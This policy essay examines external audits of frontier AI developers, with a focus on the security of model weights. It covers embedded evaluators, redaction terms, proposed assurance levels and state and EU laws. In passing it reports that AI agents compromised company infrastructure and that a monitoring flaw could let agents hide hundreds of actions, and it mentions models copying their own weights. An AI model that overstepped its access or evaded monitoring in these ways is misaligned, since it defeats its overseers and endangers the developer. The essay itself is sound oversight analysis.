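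In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for the disclosure. But readers can't know how a team that didn't depend on developers' invitations would have worded the same findings.

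During the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone accompanied both researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Evaluators who depend on a company for access can still criticize it publicly. The summary described a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

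In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

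The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be true of the same events, because an employee who tells an evaluator too much may well break a rule on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an engineer in a later audit who knows about a badly protected copy of the weights may have to guess whether telling an assessor counts as cooperation or misconduct, and the safest course is to say nothing. A developer could remove the doubt by stating in writing what information staff may give assessors.

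On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements, on differing terms, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo was to put six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish something an employee has said only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to attest.

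Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but a more sympathetic blogger, thezvi, also criticised the access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praised the choice of assessors and considered their investigations valuable, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

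Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will also use its own platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This work may be useful, but an assessor that helps to repair a model will later be judging its own repairs.

### Model behaviour and model weights

Almost all of these arrangements concern how models behave. The table lists what each evaluator was to examine and the part of that work closest to the security of the weights.

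| Arrangement | Announced subject | Closest point to weight security |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | "Practices" could include it |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons risks | None |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Adversarial testing, if it extends to the company's network |
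| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | A model that tries to copy its own weights |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | None |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration | Excluded: the parties put the extent of the security compromise out of scope |
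| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Monitoring of OpenAI's own agents | A possible way for agents to act with their users' full permissions |

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack came closest to a real threat to the weights. OpenAI has said that its agents went on to compromise parts of the company's own infrastructure after 13 July, the last day the investigators could examine. The investigators had no mandate to ask whether those systems held weights or gave access to machines that did, which an outsider worried about theft would want to know.

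The pilot bears indirectly on the same question. If an agent can act with the full permissions of the engineer who started it, and that engineer can read the weights, presumably the agent can too. But the evaluators were testing whether OpenAI would notice its agents misbehaving, so a good result would not have shown that the weights were safe from a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service.

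METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications up to 5 November 2026, shows a similar emphasis. Its reviews of company risk reports deal with misalignment, sabotage and automated research. The most likely exception came in March, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking "a subset" of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also compared what developers' safety policies say about weight security, but comparing policies doesn't show whether the companies follow them.

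METR's staff at Anthropic could probably learn more about the security of the weights than a conventional auditor. They could count the people who have permission to read the weights, and ask them why they have it, without opening any weight files themselves. The ban on seeing model architecture would barely hinder this work. But their assignment would have to include it, and the team would need someone with experience attacking networks. Until then, outside evaluators' employee-level access to Anthropic is not evidence that its weights are secure.

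### The companies' case for control

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. The people Reuters interviewed said the companies feared that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. Thieves could also steal a developer's secrets by breaking into an evaluator's systems. METR (2026), which handles unreleased models and confidential documents, reported two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believed nothing sensitive had been reached in either incident.

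Secrecy is easier to justify in audits of weight security than in tests of behaviour. If an auditor finds that a backup server accepts an old password, publishing the server's name before the developer fixes the flaw would help a thief. Even after the repair, a detailed map of the defences would help a state plan an attack.

These arguments support protecting particular facts and controlling evaluators' equipment, but not controlling their conclusions. In the pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used devices that stayed in the building, which should stop most accidental leaks whatever the report contains. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes further measures, such as strong login requirements, approved devices and limits on which models' transcripts each researcher can read. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type 1 certification, though a developer could reasonably ask for a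 Type 2 report before granting access to anything close to the weights.

Other protective measures also have drawbacks. Reuters reported proposals to have company employees observe the embedded teams and to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer may prevent theft, but an engineer will say less in front of a colleague, and METR has asked for private staff interviews for this or a similar reason. A ban on working for two developers at once would be difficult in a field where METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Requiring evaluators to use separate teams for each developer would keep most of the protection.

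Anthropic's argument about new evaluators is weaker. A new evaluator may misunderstand how a model works, but the company could correct mistakes by commenting on the draft. Requiring the company's approval also lets it block correct findings. Anthropic could instead publish its comments beside the report.

A redaction does the least harm when readers know where it is and how much it matters. If an auditor finds six ways to reach the weights and the developer has closed four, she could report those numbers, how serious the remaining two are and when she will check them again, without describing any of the six. METR's terms at Anthropic would also let her say publicly that she thought a redaction was unjustified, whereas the terms of the July pilot at OpenAI would not have let her independently tell readers that a redaction existed. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future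 evaluations.

While audits are voluntary, strict terms would probably drive developers away, and METR's staff evidently took this risk seriously when they edited their report on the Hugging Face attack. A compromise may be worth making if the alternative is no outside examination, but the resulting report deserves less confidence, even when the auditors could not get better terms.

### Government auditors

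A government auditor avoids some of these problems because a developer can't choose or pay it. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank has to admit whichever inspectors the regulator sends, while Anthropic selected METR and invited it in.

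Governments have other interests, however. An agency may have supplied the data, as NHS England had when it audited UK Biobank, and may want researchers to go on using it. A harsh finding would then lead people to question the agency's own decision to share the data. With AI, a government may be a customer of the developer or count on the industry for economic growth. CNBC reported that President Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to impede the industry's growth. Officials in such a government would know, without being told, that it would prefer a favorable audit.

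Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. Ministers can cut an agency's budget after a report they dislike, or never give it enough staff. An agency with five security engineers and 20 companies to examine will end up basing its findings on the companies' own documents, despite its official status. The US Department of Defense had a related problem when it failed to plan for a shortage of assessors to examine its contractors.

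Access can also depend on another government, even when the auditor is independent of the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American companies' models before release, but the Trump administration blocked those companies from giving it early access until October 2026, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license private organisations to verify whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would keep out incompetent firms, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one unless the government also assigned the auditor or paid the fee.

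Development banks have long faced a similar conflict because they evaluate projects they financed. The criteria of their Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG) include whether the evaluation unit chooses its own work, whether its budget is protected, and whether the board, a committee or management decides what it may disclose. A government department that buys AI models could apply the same criteria to its own auditors, for instance by preventing the officials who negotiate with the developer from controlling the auditors' budget or right to publish.

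## The proposed assurance levels for audits of AI developers

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was, even if the developer neither chose nor pays the auditor. Such an auditor may spend three weeks reading documents or three years inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) so that auditors could report how thorough their work was in a form readers can compare across companies. A high level doesn't mean that the company is secure, since a thorough auditor may conclude with high confidence that its defences are poor.

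### What counts as a frontier AI audit

Under the proposal, an auditor verifies a frontier AI developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must be a third party with deep, secure access to information that the company doesn't publish, so testing a public chatbot from outside doesn't count as an audit of its developer. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI within about a year of the best available. The proposal mainly concerns developers that keep their weights private.

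Brundage and colleagues set out eight principles. Audits should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors should judge the company as a whole and state how much assurance they offer. Their access should be deep enough to support their conclusions and secure enough to reassure the developer, and they should update those conclusions when the company changes something important. They should be independent experts, use methods that another auditor could reproduce, and report the audit's scope, what it excluded and why.

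### The four levels

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
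| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.

An AAL-1 auditor examines one AI system. She has black-box access, so she can question the model and read its answers but can't see its inner workings. She can try several versions of it and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company gives her an organisation chart, written statements about how it trained the model, and interviews with key staff. She runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and looks for obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its other documents. She takes most of what the company tells her at face value, so she would probably miss a difference between the documents and what staff actually do, and the company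 could hide an entire system from her. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that some other professions would not call work of this depth an audit.

At AAL-2 the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She gets a partial view of the inner workings of several models (grey-box access), samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company uses its computers. She reads the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and interviews people in the safety, security, policy and product teams. She also repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model she examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But she still assumes that the systems she sampled resemble the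 rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving her, so she could miss sophisticated fraud or a problem in a system she didn't sample.

AAL-3 auditors no longer assume that the developer is acting in good faith. The lead auditor stays for years, with full (white-box) access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring alerts the lead auditor to changes, and the certificate is no longer valid if a change undermines it. Someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. The lead auditor relies on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. The developer could still deceive the lead auditor by tampering with the monitoring or colluding with others, and the lead auditor might not notice a chip altered before delivery.

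AAL-4 is for parties that expect the company to cheat if it can, such as two rival governments checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Insiders can earn a bounty for reporting theft or hidden computers. Specialists also test the monitoring by attacking it. The company could then hide something only by using a method that well-funded designers had never thought of or an unknown flaw in long-studied cryptography.

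If a developer's researchers kept a second copy of the weights on their own servers, an AAL-1 auditor would not learn about it unless somebody mentioned it. An AAL-2 auditor would find it if her sample included the research servers. An AAL-3 auditor could search all the servers and should find the copy unless someone had hidden it well.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and they urge the leading companies to begin pilots. At both recommended levels, the auditor depends on the company's honesty. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. METR's staff can see far more than an AAL-1 auditor would, but they can't see model architecture, which an AAL-3 auditor could.

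### Weights and the levels

Brundage and colleagues count the theft of weights as a failure of information security, along with the theft of research or customer data and the sabotage of AI systems. They note that at least two leading developers have already had research secrets stolen. They also warn auditors about companies that protect their public products well but leave weight storage or training computers exposed. An auditor who tested only a model's filters would miss that exposure, and a thief who has the weights can ignore the filters.

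The auditor is supposed to look at the company's computing hardware and how the company is run, as well as its models. She should find out who can access the machines, in person or remotely, and who is responsible for each security control. Companies also make custom versions of their models, and the weights for some of them are stored in data centres that a customer controls. An auditor who looked only at the main product would miss these weights.

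However, most of the access and methods proposed for AAL-1 and AAL-2 are for testing models, and testing a model's responses doesn't show who can copy its weights. To assess weight security at AAL-1, an auditor would presumably have to rely on policies, statements and interviews, which are the easiest evidence to fake. An AAL-2 auditor should detect basic failures of security controls, but auditors would directly verify every important part of the security arrangements only at AAL-3. An audit may also cover only some of the four kinds of risk, so a developer could truthfully announce an AAL-2 audit that didn't examine weight security. Readers therefore need to know an audit's scope as well as its level.

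At higher assurance levels, auditors mainly become more suspicious of the company. This makes sense for finding out whether the company has secretly trained a model, because the company knows the answer. But if someone has stolen the weights, the company may know no more than the auditor does. An honest developer could hand over all its logs, and they could still be wrong because an intruder had edited them. An auditor therefore needs attack tests even when she trusts the company completely, and Brundage and colleagues want such tests to be a core part of security audits.

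The proposal is less convincing on timing. It classes a company's security among the things that change slowly and suggests a deep assessment once or twice a year. That suits policies and building security, but a manager can give 50 more people access to the weights in an afternoon. The continuous automated checks that the proposal recommends for a model's behaviour would also suit access permissions.

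Even those checks might miss some thefts. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, a small act with large consequences, and they expect auditors to find it very hard to prove that nobody has done such a thing.

### Strength and assurance

Assurance levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) because the two are numbered similarly, but security levels describe the defences themselves. A company can have SL4 defences without ever having been audited, and an auditor who does examine the company may reach a conclusion about its security level.

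A hypothetical developer, Larch, claims SL4, meaning it should withstand the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups. An AAL-1 auditor has read its policies, interviewed its head of security and found nothing to contradict the claim. A second developer, Rowan, claims only SL2, meaning it should withstand professional hackers who make a moderate effort. Its AAL-3 auditors have searched its systems for stray copies of the weights, monitored access for two years and repeatedly tried to steal a dummy file.

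An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of an audit matters. Suppose that 30 of every 100 companies claiming SL4 meet it, and that a limited audit passes 90% of those that do and 60% of those that don't. Then 69 companies pass but only 27 of them meet SL4, so Larch, which passed a limited audit, has a 39% chance of meeting it. Now suppose that 70 of every 100 companies claiming SL2 meet it, and that a thorough audit passes 90% of those and 5% of the others. Rowan, which passed a thorough audit, then has a 98% chance of meeting SL2. If Larch passed an equally thorough audit with the same defences it has now, its chance of meeting SL4 would rise to 89%.

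Larch may nevertheless be more secure than Rowan. It could fall short of SL4 and still stop a criminal gang that would defeat Rowan. But it could also fall far short, for instance because of a forgotten copy on an open server, and its limited audit does little to rule that out. An insurer covering theft by ordinary hackers could price Rowan's risk with some confidence but would have to guess at Larch's. A government worried about foreign intelligence services should ask Larch for a better audit and Rowan for better defences.

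### The auditor as another route to the weights

A more thorough audit usually requires more access, and each person with access gives a thief another person to try to bribe, impersonate or hack. For example, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the full weights of a Meta model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, in 2023, after Meta had distributed the model to approved outside researchers. Approval alone did not prevent the leak, though these researchers were not auditors, and an auditor seldom needs the full weights.

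Hurel and her co-authors, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, rated how much each type of access to a model adds to each type of risk. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google, which has its own weights to protect. They rated permission to read a model's internals, including its weights, "high" for theft, meaning theft would be significantly harder without it. They rated permission to question the model "medium", because an evaluator could use the answers to train a copy. They considered permission to alter the model the most dangerous type overall, mainly because of the risk of tampering. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and her colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also warn that stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the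 work has ended, both ordinary weaknesses, make every type of access riskier.

To prevent theft, they recommend that evaluators work with weights only in environments that allow no export and inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that other users and programs can't read. Session logs, security screening of staff and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data add further protection. To protect logins, they recommend hardware keys, the fewest possible permissions, accounts that expire automatically and a check of the evaluator's own security before she gets access. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares responsibility with the evaluator for most of the procedures and contract terms.

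Contracts that require deletion are among the weaker of these safeguards, as UK Biobank found with its downloads. A developer doesn't need such a contract if it never lets a copy leave its systems.

Hurel and colleagues don't estimate what the safeguards would cost, but they emphasise that restricted access can weaken evaluations by keeping evaluators from identifying risks. Logging an auditor's sessions can also weaken an audit. If the developer's staff can watch her searches, they can see which servers interest her and tidy them before she inspects them. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want test environments in which the audited company can't observe or influence the tests. As a compromise, a neutral custodian could keep the logs and show them to the developer after the fieldwork, or immediately if an alarm suggested theft.

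An audit of weight security can often use safer access than an audit of behaviour, because the auditor doesn't need to open the real weights. The white-box access at AAL-3 is largely for studying how models work, and an auditor checking only for theft risks could decline much of it. The auditor's notes on the defences would still need strong protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing sensitive information among several auditors. A thief who hacked one auditor would then get only part of the information, but the auditors might also miss a weakness that is visible only when the parts are combined.

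Technology may ease this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. A company might one day use one to prove that its access rules had not changed since the last audit while keeping the rules secret. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves that let an outsider evaluate a model while each side keeps its own material private. They have done so only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

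### Developer-led assessment and internal audit

The developers' own approach gives outsiders a smaller role. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes practices among its members. Internal teams do the main assessment of a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. The company decides when to bring in outsiders, and how deeply to involve them, based on whether it expects to learn something useful. The outsiders may repeat the company's tests, check its reasoning, use their own methods, or contribute expertise that the company lacks. They should receive only the information they need, and the company should protect its weights and training data from them.

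This design has advantages, because internal teams know their systems best and giving outsiders less access leaves fewer ways to steal the weights. Even outsiders who only repeat a company's tests often find errors in how the company ran them. The Frontier Model Forum also states that it does not cover broader AI auditing, so its approach can complement the assurance levels as well as compete with them.

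For weight security, the main drawback is that outsiders may miss the same weaknesses the company missed. Suppose a developer has attacked its own customer-facing servers and asks an outside firm to repeat the test. The firm could repeat it perfectly and still not discover a copy of the weights on the research servers. It would be more likely to find that copy if it could choose its own targets. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewers who only read documents learn how the developer meant its systems to work, but see little of how they perform under stress.

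An internal audit team consists of employees who examine controls that other employees run, and it normally reports to the board. The team can work all year without giving any outsider access, so it is well suited to keeping an inventory of every copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues accept that such a team can have some independence from the people who build products, but they consider it insufficient on its own. A board may reasonably rely on its internal auditors, but an insurer or a government has much less reason to, because the company employs and could dismiss them.

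Internal and external audits work well together. An outside auditor could repeat a random sample of the internal team's checks. If her results matched theirs, she could rely on more of the team's work and spend her time attacking the defences. If they didn't match, she would learn in the first week that the company's own checks may be unreliable.

### Cost, scarce auditors and false comfort

At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost little more than 1% of the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. That excludes the developer's engineering time and the cost of fixing any problems the auditor finds, and even $300,000 is a serious expense for a small developer. Brundage and colleagues reply that the assurance level should match the stakes and that automation may lower prices. They also recognise that voluntary audits put the companies that pay for them at a disadvantage, and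 they want governments to require audits when buying AI services. Complaints about cost can defeat even a requirement already in place, as shown by the US Department of War's decision to suspend outside assessments of defence contractors.

Qualified auditors are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and Brundage and colleagues treat the shortage as one of the main obstacles. They propose that lead auditors hire specialists, and that the field create an accreditation programme and train academic researchers to do some of the work. Weight security has an advantage because penetration testing is already an established trade, though few firms can simulate an attack by a state. Some auditors may also turn down the riskiest developers for fear of lawsuits, since they have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage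 and colleagues suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith. None of these measures will produce many experts quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors to do the impossible encourages them to cut corners.

The hardest objection to answer is that audits can give false comfort. Financial auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public still expects an audit to rule out fraud, which auditors don't promise. In response, they propose stating the scope and assurance level in every report, downgrading certificates when the company changes, and setting up a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the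 United States.

These measures would help a careful reader, but a developer can still shorten "limited assurance" to "independently audited" in a headline. Accountants partly avoid this problem by calling their work a review when they give only limited assurance on a company's financial statements, and reserving the word "audit" for reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues could have done the same with AAL-1, since they write that an auditor at that level takes most of the company's statements at face value.

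## What laws and voluntary agreements require

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law sets no assurance level, and the auditor will judge a developer's protection of its weights mainly against promises the developer wrote itself. Other governments require less outside checking. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California, New York and the EU generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

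### The instruments compared

SB 315 is the Illinois law, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the equivalent laws in California and New York. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House accord is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The other three are bills, which the table describes as introduced: SB 813 and AB 1405 in California in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress in 2026.

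| Instrument | Does it cover weight security? | Who sets the scope? | Who picks the auditor? | What is published? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, as a subject of the developer's framework | The law lists subjects, and the developer writes the commitments | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report | A fine, if the developer broke the law or its own framework |
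| California SB 53 | Yes, as a subject of the developer's framework | The developer | No audit required | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | A fine, if the developer broke the law or its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, as a subject of the developer's framework | The developer | No audit required | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | A fine, if the developer broke the law |
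| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with a list of measures | The developer, guided by the list | The developer, if it commissions a review | Summaries where needed, with fuller reports to the Commission | Possible investigation and fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Possibly, as part of internal controls | Each company, in practice | Each company, in practice | Nothing that the law can enforce | No legal penalty |
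| SB 813 (bill) | Depends on the certifying body's plan | The certifying body, with state approval | The developer, from approved bodies | Reports to the state | Loss of certification and the legal protection it brings |
| AB 1405 (bill) | No, it regulates auditors | Not addressed | Whoever commissions the audit | A register of auditors | Not addressed |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Federal minimum rules, then the developer | The developer, from licensed bodies for some reviews | A summary and a redacted audit report | Fines for violations, and emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks |

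### What an Illinois auditor must verify

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the law takes effect in January 2027 but its audits start a year later.

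Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

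The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law that contains these duties. Some of her criteria come from the statute. She can check that the framework addresses all ten subjects, that the developer reviewed the framework within the past year, and that the developer published the required report with each new model. She must also check that the developer did what it promised in its framework.

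The Illinois statute sets no minimum strength for the defences around model weights. It doesn't specify an attacker to defend against, a security level or any particular control. A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, but it can choose which standards to use and how much of them to adopt. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to conduct an audit but not how secure the weights should be. For weight security, an Illinois audit therefore measures compliance with the developer's own published framework, and a developer can pass it with weak defences.

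### Complying in full with a vague framework

Suppose a developer's framework makes this commitment: "We protect unreleased weights with security measures appropriate to the risk, and limit access to staff with a business need." The auditor finds that 900 people can read the weights, and that a manager has approved each of them and recorded a business need. The researchers' servers hold a second copy, and the company has a memo explaining why it considers the servers' security appropriate. The auditor can truthfully report that the developer complied in full.

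A second developer promises to keep weights only on servers listed in a central register, to let no more than 60 people read them, and to have an outside team try to steal a dummy file every year. The auditor finds that 60 people have access and that the outside team failed to get the file, but she also finds one copy of the weights on an unregistered server. She reports a material deviation, which the developer must publish. The second developer therefore gets a worse report than the first, although its defences are probably better.

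The second developer may also be fined. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, but not if it writes a weak framework that covers the required subjects. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the second developer to replace "60 people" with "a limited number of people" in its framework.

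The law requires a developer to describe its practices, and an auditor could argue that a sentence as vague as the first developer's doesn't do so. Her report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, where she could mention the 900 people. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. None of these provisions clearly requires her to call the defences inadequate.

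*AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo, reports that an earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have required auditors to identify any part of a developer's protocol that was too unclear for them to tell whether the developer had complied. Michigan's HB 4668 contained a similar requirement, but SB 315 has none. Under HB 3506 or HB 4668, the auditor would have had to flag "appropriate to the risk", and readers would have learned that the commitment was untestable.

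There are reasonable arguments for letting developers write their own criteria. Attackers improve faster than legislatures revise statutes, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about which controls the higher security levels need. A published promise also gives the state something to enforce. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that legislators should first settle what an AI audit would measure and against which standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggests borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). That would make audits easier to compare, but ISO's main security standard, ISO 27001, also lets a company decide what the audit covers and which risks to accept. A legislature could fix much of the problem more simply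 by requiring every framework to name the attackers it covers, list every place where the weights are stored and state how many people can read them.

### Access, publication and unreported thefts in Illinois

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a consultancy's income from installing the developer's models for customers would. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which isn't the same as experience in breaking into networks.

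The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The law doesn't mention access to systems or staff. She could argue that she can't verify access controls without trying some accounts, and the developer could reply that it only has to give her documents. The developer may also make her read on its premises and restrict her note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they make it harder to compare thousands of log entries.

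The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. Findings about weight security will often be the easiest to redact on these grounds. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information she reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the audit only examined documents or included an attack test.

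Under SB 315, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get access to the report only "with redactions". HB 3506 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious weakness would need other legal powers to read the redacted text.

Employees might tell the auditor what the documents leave out, but the law doesn't list the auditor among the recipients of protected reports. It protects certain safety staff who report violations to the state, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company.

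Developers don't have to report every theft of weights. They must notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to tell the state.

### California and New York

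Much of the Illinois text comes from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

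According to *AI Audits*, earlier drafts of California's SB 53 required an annual independent audit from 2030, and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement. Legislators removed both in 2025, which the memo attributes to a wider trend of dropping audits so that AI bills would pass more easily. Regulators in the two states can still punish a false statement, but only if someone discovers that it is false. An employee might do so, or an investigator might after a theft, whereas an annual auditor would be looking for false statements before any theft.

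Under SB 813 as introduced, California's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Certification was to be voluntary, so a developer with poor security could have skipped it and forgone only the legal protection. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, without requiring any developer to hire one. A register might expose dishonest auditors, but audits could still be narrow in scope.

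### The EU's code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a set standard. A developer that signs it must adopt a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists measures to protect unreleased weights. They include a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, multifactor login and limits on how many people have direct access. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

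If a developer's researchers kept a second copy of the weights on their own servers and the register omitted it, an auditor working from the Code could record a nonconformity. An auditor working under Illinois law could do so only if the developer had promised to keep a register or the copy broke some other commitment it had made.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is weak on who checks a developer's security. Its appendix calls for independent external security reviews, attack tests and rewards for people who report flaws. A developer should include the results of any such reviews in the Model Report it sends to the Commission, or explain why there are none. *AI Audits* emphasises that this is a way to demonstrate compliance, not a legal duty to have an audit. By September 2025 the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety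 and security chapter.

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the Code's list matters in practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million that Illinois can seek for a first violation.

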